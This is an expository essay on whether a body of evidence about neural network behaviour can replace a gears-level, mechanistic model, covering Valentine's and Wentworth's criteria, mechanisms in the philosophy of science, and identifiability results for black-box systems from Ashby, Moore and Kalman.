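# Gears-level models and black boxes: can accumulated evidence replace a mechanistic theory of deep networks?

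## The question and the background it needs

A gears-level model describes how a system's parts fit together and act on one another. A black-box model relates the system's inputs to its outputs without describing what happens in between. Most sciences use both, and people have long asked how far a large enough body of observations can stand in for a theory of the parts. The question matters in practice for deep neural networks, the learning systems behind current artificial intelligence, because experimenters have published many findings about how these networks behave but there is no agreed theory of why.

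*Gears vs Behavior* (Wentworth, 2019) illustrates the word "gears" with a literal example, a sealed gearbox with a crank on one side and a wheel on the other. The organisers of an open competition want to predict the wheel's rotation from the crank's. They collect hundreds of thousands of measurements, release 70% of them to the competitors and keep the other 30% to test the entries. Hundreds of teams submit algorithms, and several of the best teams merge theirs into one large statistical model that predicts the wheel's rotation almost perfectly. But nothing in the model represents the gears, so an engineer about to open the box would learn nothing from it about what to expect inside.

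A black-box model describes only a system's behaviour. It may be a formula, a table of past results or a huge learned function. It implies nothing about what lies between input and output, except that the inside must be able to produce the behaviour. Wentworth's example is a pair of boxes, one with three gears and one with five, that look identical from outside. In a simple chain, neighbouring gears turn in opposite directions, so with any odd number the last gear turns the same way as the first. The competition's winning model predicts the behaviour of both boxes equally well.

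A gears-level model adds claims about the inside of the box, which someone who opens it can check. By Wentworth's definition, a model is gears-level if it could predict all the visible behaviour correctly and still turn out to be false when the box is opened. LessWrong's *Gears-Level*, a reference page on a discussion site about reasoning, traces the term to Valentine's *Gears in understanding* (2017), published two years before Wentworth's definition. Valentine also began with gears in an opaque box, but with a slightly different emphasis on how tightly a model's variables constrain one another. Someone who sees the whole chain of gears and knows which way one turns can work out the direction of all the others, and cannot coherently imagine one of them reversed. Valentine offered three informal tests for this tightness and acknowledged that they fall short of a definition.

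### Deep networks in brief

A deep neural network is a mathematical function composed of many small ones, called neurons. Each neuron takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum to produce its *activation*. Neurons are arranged in *layers*, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. "Deep" means that there are several layers. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations vary with the input. Practitioners also call the trained network a "model", but a gears-level or black-box model is somebody's account *of* the network. To avoid confusion, it helps to use "network" for the system and "model" for the account.

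Nobody chooses the weights by hand. Developers start from random values and let an algorithm adjust them on *training data*, examples for which the right answer is known. A *loss* function measures how far the network's outputs lie from those answers. The usual algorithm is *gradient descent*. It computes the gradient, which lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and then moves every weight a little way downhill:

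new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

A single neuron with two weights and no activation function illustrates this. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The training data is one example, with inputs 1 and 2 and correct answer 5, and the loss is the squared error. With both weights at 0, the output is 0 and the loss is 25. The slopes of the loss are −10 for w₁ and −20 for w₂, so a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weights to 1 and 2. The output is now 1×1 + 2×2 = 5 and the loss is 0, so training is finished after one step.

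The example did not determine those weights, however. Any of the infinitely many pairs with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits it perfectly, including 1 and 2, 3 and 1, and 5 and 0. For new inputs of 2 and 1, these three pairs give 4, 7 and 10, and the training data provide no reason to prefer one answer over another. This is why researchers keep back *test data*, like the 30% locked away in the gearbox competition. Success on the test data is evidence of *generalisation*, which *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) defines as accurate prediction on new data from the same underlying distribution as the training data.

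Gradient descent ended at 1 and 2 because, as Lavie and colleagues explain, on linear problems like this one it reaches the solution with the smallest norm when it starts from zero. The smallest norm means the smallest sum of squared weights, which is 5 here, against 10 and 25 for the alternatives. If it starts from 4 and 0 instead, one step at the same learning rate leads to 4.2 and 0.4, which also fits the training example exactly but gives 8.8 on the new inputs. A learning system's *inductive bias* is its tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. In a real network, the bias depends on the architecture (how many neurons there are and how they connect), the starting weights and the details of the algorithm.

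Researchers disagree about how much of the good performance of large networks this idea explains. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that it explains most of what people find puzzling about generalisation. His running example fits a polynomial of very high order to points on a straight line. Countless settings of the coefficients pass through every point, but a penalty that grows with the power of the term selects the straight line. Wilson argues that flexibility with a mild preference for simplicity is enough, and that decades-old mathematical frameworks already describe why. Lavie and colleagues more cautiously treat the preference for "simpler" solutions in deep networks as a hypothesis, and they note that networks often generalise well even where the conditions of the existing proofs fail. Even if Wilson is right about why networks generalise, his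 argument does not show which of the simple solutions a particular network has found. He himself counts the internal representations that networks learn among the things still distinctive about them.

### Why a readable network counts as a black box

Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, distinguish two reasons for calling a system a black box. One is restricted access. American courts, for example, use a program called COMPAS to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and its owner keeps the workings secret. The other is complexity, which prevents even the owner from understanding the system. Commercial networks are often closed to outsiders, as COMPAS is, but their own developers can read every number in a trained network and still not understand it because it is too complex.

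In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue strongly that deep learning systems are open to inspection. The architecture, data, task and learning rule are all explicit, and an experimenter can record every weight, activation and gradient during training. They conclude that the obstacle to a theory is complexity, not "opacity". Philosophers tend to use "opacity" to mean the inability to follow so many steps, so the disagreement is mostly about the word.

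The complexity comes from how the weights depend on one another during training. If a second layer with a single weight v multiplies the output of the two-weight neuron, the correction to w₁ contains v as a factor, and the correction to v contains both w₁ and w₂. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe the general case as a feedback loop in which each weight's next step depends on the state of the whole network and then changes that state. Small choices at the start can have large effects. Stein and Raidl cite a 2015 experiment in which a network failed to train at all when its random starting weights were drawn from one bell curve, but trained successfully when they were drawn from another that differed in one parameter.

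A large language model, the kind of network that produces text, can have billions or even trillions of such parameters. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, Martin Wattenberg of Harvard compares the developer to someone who has watered and weeded a tomato plant but still has no idea how it works. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, likewise writes in its research note *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) that its staff design the rules of training but not the particular behaviours that result.

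The gearbox analogy is slightly misleading here. Seeing the three gears in a box is more or less enough to understand how it works. A network's weights can be listed completely and exactly, and a computer can reproduce every output from them, but a person who has the list may still be unable to predict what the network will do with the next input without running it. A useful gears-level model of a network therefore has to be coarser than the network. It must identify parts that are larger than single weights and few enough to reason about, and describe how they constrain one another. Simon and colleagues want the same of a theory of training, and observe that a map at the full resolution of the world would be of little use.

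### Accumulated findings in place of a theory

No mechanistic theory covers deep networks in general. Simon and colleagues, who believe a theory is coming, concede that no unified framework yet explains why or how networks learn what they do. Developers found most of their methods by trial and error, and theory plays little part in daily practice. Yet practitioners know a great deal about what tends to work and what tends to go wrong.

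*Evidence Sets*, posted on the Alignment Forum by bayesian_kitten in December 2021, starts from that observation. It proposes collecting published findings about the inductive biases of deep networks and judging whether each still holds as networks grow. The author hopes that "a large, interconnected Evidence Set might give a degree of gears-level understanding" of systems otherwise treated as black boxes. The author also says that good intuitions about inductive biases and past results make up most of what machine-learning researchers call experience, and that a written list would be a first step towards making that experience explicit.

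The author labels the post exploratory, based on some 60 to 80 hours of study, and hedges the claim. The claim is still worth taking seriously, because much engineering knowledge has this form. It depends on the word "interconnected". A hundred unrelated findings about behaviour are a hundred small black-box models. If the findings share quantities and conditions, so that revising one forces revisions elsewhere, the collection begins to have the tightness Valentine wanted, although it may still contain no claim about the inside of any network.

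Whether such a collection could replace a theory depends on what the theory is for. A theory has at least three uses, and the gearbox provides an example of each.

The least demanding task is prediction under familiar conditions. The competition's winning model does this very well, and Wentworth grants that a model without gears can too, given abundant data and no change in the inputs or the system. The limiting case is Solomonoff induction, an idealised procedure that weighs every computable hypothesis against the data and eventually predicts as well as possible without examining the system's internal workings. For a deep network, this task might mean forecasting the test error of a slightly larger version trained in the same way.

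Intervention requires a better explanation, one good enough that someone can change the system and know roughly what will follow. Suppose the gearbox has a switch on top that disconnects the gears, and nobody has ever thrown it. Past measurements won't show what the switch does, but a person who can see the mechanism can find out by looking. Developers of networks make changes of this kind all the time, to the data, the starting weights or the learning rate. Stein and Raidl borrow the term "pragmatic understanding" for what developers would need, which is the ability to foresee the qualitative consequences of a set-up without calculating them exactly, and to control the outcome. They find little of it for starting weights, where there are few principled guidelines and choosing well is often guesswork. A sufficiently rich record of past choices might reduce the guesswork without supplying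 a mechanism, and the 2021 proposal looks most promising here.

Knowing the gears can also give assurance about cases that nobody has observed. If a motor turns the crank faster than any hand has, someone who knows the gears can reason about whether the wheel will keep to the old pattern, provided that the gears hold together at that speed. Someone with only the measurements has to extrapolate from slower speeds.

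Doboszewski and Elder argue that assurance does not always require opening the box. Their example is the Event Horizon Telescope, which combines radio dishes around the world to make images of black holes. Its data are so sparse that many different images fit them, much as many pairs of weights fitted the single training example. Machine learning could speed up the analysis, and they think astronomers may trust an opaque algorithm for this as long as other methods independently check its results, just as users of a microscope can learn to rely on it without a theory of its optics. Where such checks exist, Doboszewski and Elder see little need for interpretable algorithms. They are warier about algorithms that depend on simulations of Sagittarius A\*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, because astronomers do not properly understand those simulations either.

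That argument shows that a track record can justify trust, but only over a specified range of conditions and only if independent checks exist. The motor takes the crank outside that range. A test set cannot check the model there, because the 30% of measurements that the organisers held back came from the same hand-turned crank as the other 70%.

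## What makes a model gears-level

Whether a collection of findings can replace a gears-level model depends on what makes a model gears-level. Valentine calls a model gears-level when its variables constrain one another, and Wentworth when it makes claims about the inside of the system. Many familiar models have both properties, so people tend to use "gears-level" for either one without noticing the difference.

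### Valentine's tests

The tests in *Gears in understanding* are questions to ask about a model:

- If the model proved false, how much else would follow from the failure?
- Could the model be accurate while one of its variables had a different value, or is that incoherent?
- Could someone who forgot the value of one variable work it out again from the others?

Valentine asks about failure only for models that "pay rent", his phrase for models that lead people to expect some observations rather than others.

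In a row of three interlocked gears in an open box, if the left-hand gear turns counterclockwise, the right-hand gear must too. Its direction follows from the others and cannot coherently differ, so the model passes the second and third tests. If the right-hand gear turns clockwise instead, the model is wrong, but only a few errors are possible, so an observer would know what to look for next. Valentine suggests that one of the gears might sit on a vertical track and slide upwards instead of rotating.

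With the lid closed, the right-hand gear might turn either way, and someone who forgets the direction can't work it out again. Someone who guesses wrong learns at most whether the number of gears is odd or even, and only if the contents are simple. Valentine adds Joe, who has peeked inside and reports that the right-hand gear turns clockwise. While the lid is closed, Joe's report is decent evidence, and more witnesses would strengthen it. Once the lid is open, his report and the model of the gears can't both be right, however many people agree with him.

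The other main example is the addition rule "carry the 1". To add 25 and 18, a pupil adds 5 and 8 to get 13, writes down the 3 and carries the 1 to the next column, where 1 + 2 + 1 makes 4, so the answer is 43. A pupil can do this correctly without knowing what the 1 stands for. Someone who understands place value knows that it stands for ten of the thirteen units, moved to the tens column.

Suppose the pupil counts out 25 tokens and another 18, and the total isn't 43. The pupil can conclude only that the method doesn't work for tokens. Valentine would be very confident that he had made a mistake in the sum or the count. The pupil can also imagine a world in which the method works without carrying, which Valentine finds impossible to think through. A pupil who forgets the teacher's instruction is stuck, but someone who understands place value would notice an extra ten and have to put it somewhere.

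The arithmetic example is more revealing than the gearbox because the pupil and the expert predict the same answer to every sum, yet their models differ on all three tests. The tests therefore measure something other than predictive success. Valentine also distinguishes gears from accuracy, since a model can have many gears and still be false.

In the discussion under the post, he illustrated the question about failure with nonsense words. If someone claims that all blergs are fizzles, finding one blerg that isn't refutes the claim, but we learn nothing more. Someone else might claim that all blergs are fizzles because blergs eat snargles, and everything that eats snargles becomes a fizzle. The same discovery would then show that either some blergs don't eat snargles or some snargle-eaters don't become fizzles. Both claims make the same prediction about blergs, but when the second one fails,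 we know more about where the mistake is.

A reader gave the more ordinary example of his Facebook posts, which got the most replies at about 8 pm. He thought this was because people had finished dinner and were online. Valentine answered that the correlation by itself has basically no gears. The dinner explanation is a proposed gear, because if a post at that hour got no replies, he would have reason to doubt that people were online then.

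When another reader said they were confused about what gears were, Valentine replied that he was too. A commenter then suggested that gears track how far a person's beliefs are interrelated. For example, a visitor to a planet where matches won't light should begin to doubt her other beliefs about chemistry, including how her own body gets energy from oxygen. Valentine agreed, though it bothered him that he couldn't define "interrelated" precisely. We can call what he was after *coupling*, the degree to which the value of one variable in a model fixes or strongly limits the values of the others.

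### Wentworth's criterion

Wentworth's definition requires a different property, *commitment about internals*. A gears-level model makes claims about what is inside the box, so opening the box could refute it even if it predicts all the visible behaviour. The competition's winning model makes no such claims.

In a later review of his own post, Wentworth argued that Valentine had pointed to a cluster of models without explaining why the three tests pick out the same ones. He thought his own definition explained why. If a model has internal structure, people can use that structure to infer one variable from the rest, and if the model fails, they learn something more about the world.

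His example divides a gearbox into two smaller ones. Someone first has to check that the halves don't affect each other through a hidden route. Such checks are one reason gears-level models take a lot of work to build, a theme of Wentworth's *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments* (2019). After the check, the model can predict how one half will behave when somebody hits the other with a hammer, even if nobody has ever recorded that happening.

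The illustration is persuasive, but the division both makes a claim about what is in the box and specifies how the two halves are connected. Wentworth's explanation of the tests works only if every claim about what is inside also specifies how the parts are connected.

### Two accounts of a failed training run

While arguing that the typical machine-learning researcher lacks gears-level models, Wentworth compared two explanations of why training a network might fail. He stressed that neither had to be correct, because the comparison is about gears.

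Both explanations treat the loss as the height of a landscape in which the weights give the position. In the first, gradient descent gets stuck in a *local minimum*, a hollow that is not the lowest point. The natural test is to restart training from many random positions and see whether it goes better.

The rival explanation is that the landscape has a high *condition number*. With very many weights, bad hollows should be rare, because the ground has to rise in every direction at once to form one. But long, narrow valleys should be common, and gradient descent moves along them very slowly.

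Two weights, a and b, are enough to see why. Let the loss be

loss = ½(100a² + b²)

The lowest point is at a = 0 and b = 0. The slope is 100a in the a direction and b in the b direction. Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes, so it is 100 in the a direction and 1 in the b direction. The condition number is the largest curvature divided by the smallest, which is 100 here. The landscape is a valley with steep walls and a gently sloping floor.

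With these slopes, each step of gradient descent multiplies a by (1 − 100 × learning rate) and b by (1 − learning rate). If the learning rate is above 0.02, the multiplier for a is below −1, so a grows in magnitude with each step and training diverges. The steep direction therefore limits the learning rate for both a and b.

A learning rate of 0.019 is just within the limit and multiplies a by −0.9 and b by 0.981 at each step. If both weights start at 1, a goes to −0.9, then 0.81, then −0.73, changing sign at each step as it shrinks, while b goes to 0.981, 0.962 and 0.944. After 100 steps a is almost 0, but b is still about 0.15 and takes about 240 steps in total to reach 0.01. If the curvature were 100 in both directions, the condition number would be 1, and a learning rate of 0.01 would bring both weights to the minimum in a single step.

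For a real network, the curvatures come from the *Hessian*, the table of all the second derivatives of the loss. This table is far too large to write out, but researchers can estimate its condition number without computing the whole table, which is the first check Wentworth proposes. They can also try an algorithm that copes better with narrow valleys, such as conjugate gradient, or look for a back-and-forth pattern in successive updates. The condition-number account implies that the results of these checks will agree. If the condition number were modest, or unrelated to how well training went, Wentworth would revise several other beliefs about networks. The local-minima account suggests basically one test, and little else depends on its result.

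Wentworth says that the local-minima account makes no predictions about what is going on inside, which seems too strong. A local minimum is a feature of the landscape, just as a valley is. At a local minimum the slopes are zero and no direction curves downwards, and researchers can check for both. But the account gives no reason to expect many different measurements to agree. Wentworth allows that it could be one component of a larger model with more gears. The example is therefore better evidence of a difference in coupling than in commitment about internals.

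### Degree, or all or nothing?

Valentine thinks of gears as a spectrum, from unconnected facts to a system of axioms with clear deductions. He gives the example that his mother likes learning about history. To a stranger this is an isolated fact, and the opposite would have been just as believable. If Valentine learned that it was false, he would start to doubt his understanding of why she likes working with herbs and spending time with her family. His model of her is incomplete, but it has more gears than the stranger's.

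Wentworth insists that the distinction is all or nothing. A commenter objected that every gears-level model contains black boxes, citing an experiment in which people slide weights along a wheel to make it roll down a ramp as fast as possible. Someone with an equation for the wheel can work out new settings when the slope changes, while someone who found the best settings by trial and error has to start again. But the equation depends on laws of physics that its user takes on trust, so if the constants of physics changed, the user would be no better off than anyone else.

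Wentworth replied that every model treats its smallest pieces as black boxes, and that what counts is whether it has more than one piece. Game theory, which analyses how agents respond to one another's choices, is gears-level by this standard even though the agents themselves are black boxes. An average of several unrelated forecasts isn't gears-level, even if each forecast has gears, because the average doesn't represent how the forecasts fit together. Another commenter thought this standard would count almost any model other than a lookup table as gears-level, so people would still want to know *how* gears-like a model was.

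Distinguishing coupling from commitment resolves much of this disagreement. Commitment is whether a model makes any claim about the inside of a system, and Wentworth is right that the first such claim is a change of kind. Coupling comes in degrees, as Valentine said, since a forgotten value might be recoverable exactly, roughly, or not at all.

A 2021 discussion thread, *Is “gears-level” just a synonym for “mechanistic”?*, asked whether a more ordinary word would do. Participants suggested "mechanistic", "reductionist", "causal" and "white box", but found cases that several of these words don't fit. One case was a supposed proof that P ≠ NP, an unproved conjecture that some problems have answers that are easy to check but hard to find. A person might believe the proof because the computer scientist Scott Aaronson does, or because they have read it and checked that every step holds. Only someone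 who has read the proof has a gears-level understanding of it, but neither belief is about causes, since mathematical facts don't cause one another.

Someone else in the thread gave the example of perpetual motion machines. An engineer can reject any design because energy is conserved. That argument is rigorous, but it does not show which part of the machine will fail to do what the inventor hopes. Another participant thought "mechanistic" could describe a single neat equation with no moving parts, whose user would not know how to change it if the underlying process changed. The participants never reached agreement, and LessWrong's reference page still lists Valentine's tests and Wentworth's criterion without reconciling them.

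### Mechanisms in the philosophy of science

Philosophers of science worked on a similar idea well before either post. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, describe mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a final one. The entities are the parts, and the activities are what the parts do, such as turning, binding or repelling. Machamer and colleagues make the claim for molecular biology and neurobiology and leave open how far it applies to other sciences.

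Their most detailed example is the sodium channel, a protein in the membrane of a nerve cell. At rest, the inside of the cell is about 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. Part of the protein is a positively charged helix. When positive charge spreads along the inside of the cell, it repels the helix, which rotates and opens a pore. Another part of the protein then bends into the pore, and the arrangement of its charges makes the pore selective for sodium. Sodium ions, which are positive, flow in, and the inside can reach about 50 millivolts positive.

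This account is tightly coupled and makes claims about internals. If the charges on the helix were negative, the arriving positive charge would attract the helix instead of repelling it, so changing that detail would require changing other parts of the account. Every stage is a claim about parts of the cell that a biologist can investigate.

Machamer and colleagues also address the worry that gears contain black boxes. They observe that explanations "bottom out" in parts and activities that a field accepts as unproblematic. Molecular biologists usually stop at molecules and chemical bonds rather than going down to quantum mechanics. Similarly, someone who explains a gearbox need not explain why steel is rigid. Machamer and colleagues call a description a "sketch" if it has gaps in its stages or parts that nobody can yet spell out, so their scheme includes half-finished gears-level models.

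They agree with Valentine that an account can make sense of something and still be wrong. In 1954 James Watson proposed that RNA, a molecule related to DNA, has holes of various shapes, and that amino acids drop into these holes in a particular order before joining to form a protein. This showed how the order *might* arise. But most of a cell's RNA is in its ribosomes, where proteins form, and biologists found that ribosomal RNA differs little between species. Its holes could hardly vary enough to produce so many different proteins. Watson's proposal was specific enough that this one finding counted heavily against it. The eventual explanation kept the idea that RNA fixes the order, but involved another kind of RNA and weak chemical bonds instead of holes.

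Machamer and colleagues, however, are stricter than Valentine about regularities. They hold that the activities that sustain a regularity explain it, and that redescribing it as a series of several regularities does not. If they are right, no list of findings about deep networks will explain those networks, however well the findings connect. But *Evidence Sets* aims for less than a full explanation, and people may be able to predict or control a system without explaining it.

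None of these writers offers a definition strict enough to settle every case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, philosophers who write about mechanisms have generally avoided necessary and sufficient conditions and instead described how scientists use the term. Valentine's informal tests take a similar approach. Difficult cases are still useful because they show what each criterion detects.

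### Where coupling and commitment come apart

The ideal gas law relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of a gas:

PV = nRT

Here n is the amount of gas, R is a constant, and the temperature is in kelvin, which count from absolute zero. In a sealed cylinder with a piston, the amount of gas doesn't change, so nR is a fixed number and a single set of readings determines it. Suppose the cylinder holds 25 litres at 100 kilopascals (roughly atmospheric pressure) and 300 kelvin (a warm room). Then nR is 100 × 25 ÷ 300, or 8.33 in these units. Later an experimenter pushes in the piston and records a volume of 20 litres and a pressure of 150 kilopascals, but loses the temperature reading. The temperature must have been 150 × 20 ÷ 8.33, or 360 kelvin.

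The law also does well on Valentine's other tests. Nobody can coherently suppose that the same gas, still at 20 litres and 150 kilopascals, was at 330 kelvin. If a thermometer does show 330, either the cylinder now holds about 9% more gas than before, one of the readings is wrong, or this gas doesn't behave ideally under these conditions. The experimenter can check these three possibilities.

Yet the law doesn't describe the inside of a gas. Newton showed that stationary particles, each repelling its neighbours, could account for the relation between pressure and volume. Physicists now derive the whole law from particles that move freely and strike the walls. These pictures differ as much as the three-gear and five-gear boxes, and the law is compatible with both. It is a black-box model by Wentworth's criterion, though its variables are very tightly coupled.

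The test for forgotten values demands little of a model with only two variables, so even a rule that just connects inputs to outputs can count as coupled in this sense. With the winning model in the gearbox competition, someone who has forgotten the crank's position can recover it from the wheel's, as long as no two crank positions give the same wheel position. The gas law achieves more because a single equation relates four quantities, any of which can be the unknown, and because a failure points to particular possible causes.

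A lookup table has neither property. A printed table of every sum from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 has 10,000 entries, and within that range its answers are as good as those of someone who understands place value. But if ink covers the entry for 25 + 18, the other 9,999 entries don't determine what was there. A reader may notice that 24 + 18 is 42 and 26 + 18 is 44, and fill in 43, but only by using a rule that isn't part of the table. Likewise, a misprint in one entry doesn't affect the others.

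The opposite case is the competition's winning model with an added claim that the middle gear is made of brass. The enlarged model predicts the wheel perfectly, and an engineer could refute it by opening the box and finding a steel gear, so it now literally meets Wentworth's definition of gears-level. But the metal doesn't affect which way the wheel turns, so every prediction about the wheel would hold even if the gear were steel, and someone who forgot the metal couldn't work it out from the crank and the wheel.

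The fact about brass connects to other things people know. Brass isn't magnetic, so someone might be able to check for it with a magnet, without opening the box. But the fact has no bearing on the behaviour that the model is supposed to predict. Wentworth presumably meant structure rather than loose facts. If so, his definition must also require coupling, because making definite claims about internals doesn't guarantee it.

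A printout of a network's weights is a much larger example. It records billions of true facts about the network's inside, but as a bare list it has no more coupling than the addition table. The coupling comes from knowing how the weights combine. For example, the trained two-weight neuron described earlier satisfied w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, so someone who knows this equation and has lost w₁ can recover it from w₂.

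| Model | Coupling | Commitment about internals |
|---|---|---|
| Table of sums | None | None |
| Ideal gas law | Tight | None |
| Winning model plus "the middle gear is brass" | None between the metal and the wheel | One loose fact |
| Printout of a network's weights | None as a bare list | Very extensive |
| Visible chain of gears | Tight | Yes |

Findings that share quantities can become coupled without any theory of the mechanism, as gases again show. Two older regularities are that a gas's pressure times its volume does not change at constant temperature, and that its volume is proportional to temperature at constant pressure. If the same 25 litres of gas, at 100 kilopascals and 300 kelvin, is heated to 360 kelvin at constant pressure, it expands to 30 litres by the second regularity. If it is then compressed back to 25 litres at 360 kelvin, its pressure rises to 100 × 30 ÷ 25 = 120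 kilopascals by the first.

So the same gas, heated from 300 to 360 kelvin in a rigid 25-litre container, should also reach 120 kilopascals. Neither regularity covers this case by itself, but together they predict the result without anyone having tried it. The inference assumes that pressure depends only on the current volume and temperature, not on how the gas reached them. If the gauge shows 110 kilopascals instead, either one of the two regularities fails somewhere in this range or that assumption is wrong.

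Valentine told the reader who brought up the Facebook posts that a correlation has no gears until something connects the two variables. With gases, that connection can be another regularity. This is the most favourable reading of "interconnected" in the 2021 proposal. If one finding related a network's test error to the amount of training data, and another related the amount of data to the cost of training, together they would imply a relationship between error and cost. If measurements contradicted that relationship, there would be reason to re-examine both findings.

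Combining findings about a system's behaviour doesn't produce a claim about its internals, though. Someone could combine every regularity about the pressure, volume and temperature of gases and still have no claim about molecules. Observations of behaviour can only partly narrow down what is inside a system, so findings about what networks do would leave open how their weights and activations work.

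But a finding can also be about a network's internals. Suppose experiments showed that training is slow whenever the condition number is high. This would be only a correlation and wouldn't identify the cause, but anyone could check it by measuring the curvature of the loss. A body of evidence that included such findings would cover internals, but only the quantities that somebody had thought to measure.

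## What a system's behaviour reveals about its inside

The two-weight neuron described earlier had only one training example, and infinitely many pairs of weights fitted it. With a second example, in which inputs of 2 and 1 should give 4, the only weights that fit both are 1 and 2. Once the layer with the single weight v is added, however, doubling v and halving both w₁ and w₂ leaves the output unchanged for every possible input, so even a complete record of the network's behaviour would not show which weights it has.

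*Identifiability* is the question of whether the available kind of data, if noiseless and unlimited, could single out one account of a system's internals. Engineers and mathematicians worked out much of the answer between 1956 and 1963, and their results apply to any system that people can test only from outside.

### The sealed box

*An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) traces the black box to a problem in electrical engineering. An engineer is given a sealed box. He can apply any voltage to its input terminals and observe the result at its output terminals, and he has to deduce what he can about the contents. The problem sometimes arose in practice, as when a secret bomb-sight broke down and someone had to decide without opening it whether it was worth repairing. Ashby thought that a clinician testing a patient with brain damage has the same problem, and so does a child learning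 to work a door handle.

Every investigation of this kind produces what Ashby calls a *protocol*, a record of the input and output at successive times. In one of his examples the input is either α or β, the output is f, g, h or j, and the protocol has 17 entries. The experimenter sorts them by asking which output came next after each combination:

| Input | Next output after f | after g | after h | after j |
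|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | f | j | j | f |
| β | h | not seen | h | f |

Whenever a combination recurred, the same output followed, so the box behaved like a deterministic machine. The table is much more useful than the raw record, but it contains no new information. Ashby concludes that, for a given choice of inputs and outputs, all knowledge of a black box comes from "re-coding the protocol".

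One cell of the table is empty. The output g occurred only at the start, and no entry leads back to it, so further tests on this box can't fill the gap. Ashby calls such states inaccessible. Psychologists who study learning often meet them. An animal that has learned something can't return to its untrained state, so they usually switch to a new animal.

Even a full table of a circuit's inputs and outputs would not reveal its wiring. Suppose a circuit conducts only when two relays are both switched on. The simplest design puts a contact from each relay in a row, so that current has to pass through both. Adding more identical rows beside the first would not change when the circuit conducts. Ashby cites Claude Shannon's proof that indefinitely many networks can produce any given behaviour.

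Two systems can behave identically even if their contents are physically different. Ashby describes a shaft that turns a heavy wheel through a spring while a trough of liquid slows the wheel. He compares it with an electrical circuit made of a coil, a resistor and a capacitor. If an engineer chooses the electrical values to match the mechanical ones and starts both systems from rest, their output dials agree for every sequence of inputs. If the middle of each system were covered, an observer could not distinguish them by any number of tests. Behaviour therefore specifies a mechanism only "up to an isomorphism", meaning that it identifies a pattern that physically different systems can share.

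### Machines of unknown size

An experimenter who fills in a table like Ashby's also has to judge when the record is long enough to identify the machine. The mathematician Edward Moore studied this problem for *finite-state machines*, which have a limited number of internal states. Each input moves the machine from one state to another, and the output depends on the state. Moore proved in 1956 that if such a machine is completely unknown, no finite series of experiments can pick it out from all the possible ones.

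Someone presses a button on a box a thousand times, and the lamp on the box stays dark. The lamp may never light, or the box may contain a counter that lights it on press 1,001. If that press does nothing either, the counter may be set to a higher number. Each longer test rules out some mechanisms but leaves infinitely many others possible.

A thousand presses alone could not show that the lamp will never light, but nine can if the engineer knows that the machine has at most ten states. Suppose the lamp is dark at the start and after each of nine presses. Either the machine has now been through all ten of its states, or it has returned to an earlier one and is repeating a cycle. In both cases the lamp will stay dark however often anyone presses the button.

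Experiments can settle how a machine behaves, but not how many states it has. A machine with ten states that all give the same output is indistinguishable from a machine with one state that gives that output. *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) quotes a theorem of Moore's about machines in which some sequence of inputs leads from any state to any other. Among all the machines that no experiment can distinguish from a given one, exactly one has the fewest states, apart from differences in labelling. Experiments can at best identify this smallest machine, and the one in the box may well be larger.

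### Two boxes with the same response

The control theorist Rudolf Kalman reached a similar conclusion about systems that change continuously. His theorems cover *linear* systems, in which doubling the input doubles the output and the responses to separate inputs add up.

Suppose two linear elements have the *transfer functions* 1/(s+1) and 1/(s+2), which describe how each element responds to any input. In response to a sharp pulse of unit size, the first element's output jumps to 1 and then fades as e⁻ᵗ, where t is the time in seconds. The second element's output also jumps to 1 but fades faster, as e⁻²ᵗ. After one second, the outputs are 0.368 and 0.135.

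An engineer could join them in series, so that the slow element's output becomes the fast element's input. Transfer functions in series multiply:

1/(s+1) × 1/(s+2) = 1/((s+1)(s+2))

She could also put them in parallel, so that both receive the same input, and subtract the fast element's output from the slow one's:

1/(s+1) − 1/(s+2) = ((s+2) − (s+1))/((s+1)(s+2)) = 1/((s+1)(s+2))

After a pulse, both boxes give the same output, e⁻ᵗ − e⁻²ᵗ, which rises from zero to a peak of 0.25 after about 0.7 seconds and has fallen to 0.233 after one second. If both boxes start at rest, any input will produce the same output from both.

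The engineer can tell them apart by disconnecting an element. In the series box the signal has to pass through both elements, so cutting out either one leaves no output. In the parallel box the other element carries on by itself. One second after a pulse, the outputs are:

| | Series box | Parallel box |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.233 | 0.233 |
| Fast element disconnected | 0 | 0.368 |
| Slow element disconnected | 0 | −0.135 |

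Some changes reveal less. If she replaced the fast element with a plain wire, both boxes would give 0.368 after one second and differ only at the instant of the pulse.

In Kalman's terms the two boxes are equivalent because they differ only by a change of internal coordinates. If the slow and fast elements output x₁ and x₂ in the series box, and z₁ and z₂ in the parallel box, then x₁ = z₁ and x₂ = z₁ − z₂ for any input. Each pair can be calculated from the other, so both contain the same information. The inputs and outputs are physical quantities that anyone can measure from outside, but no such measurement gives a reason to prefer one set of internal variables over the other.

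This is easy to confuse with being unable to work out a system's internal state. A system is *observable* if measurements of its output are enough to reconstruct its state, and *Observability and Controllability of Nonlinear Networks* describes the classic test for linear systems as giving a yes-or-no answer. Both boxes pass this test. One second after the pulse, the output is 0.233 and falling at 0.097 per second. From these two numbers, an engineer can calculate that the fast element's output is 0.233 if she assumes the series layout, or 0.135 if she assumes the parallel one. Either calculation is exact, but the measurements don't show which layout to assume.

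### Parts that leave no trace

In both of these boxes every element affects the output. Kalman also considered systems with parts that outside tests cannot detect. He divided a linear system's internal variables into four groups, according to whether the inputs can influence them and whether they affect the outputs. His main result is that the responses of a system initially at rest identify only the part that the inputs can influence and that affects the outputs, and only up to a change of coordinates. Kalman remarked that Moore's theorem about the smallest machine concerns the same abstract facts in a different mathematical framework.

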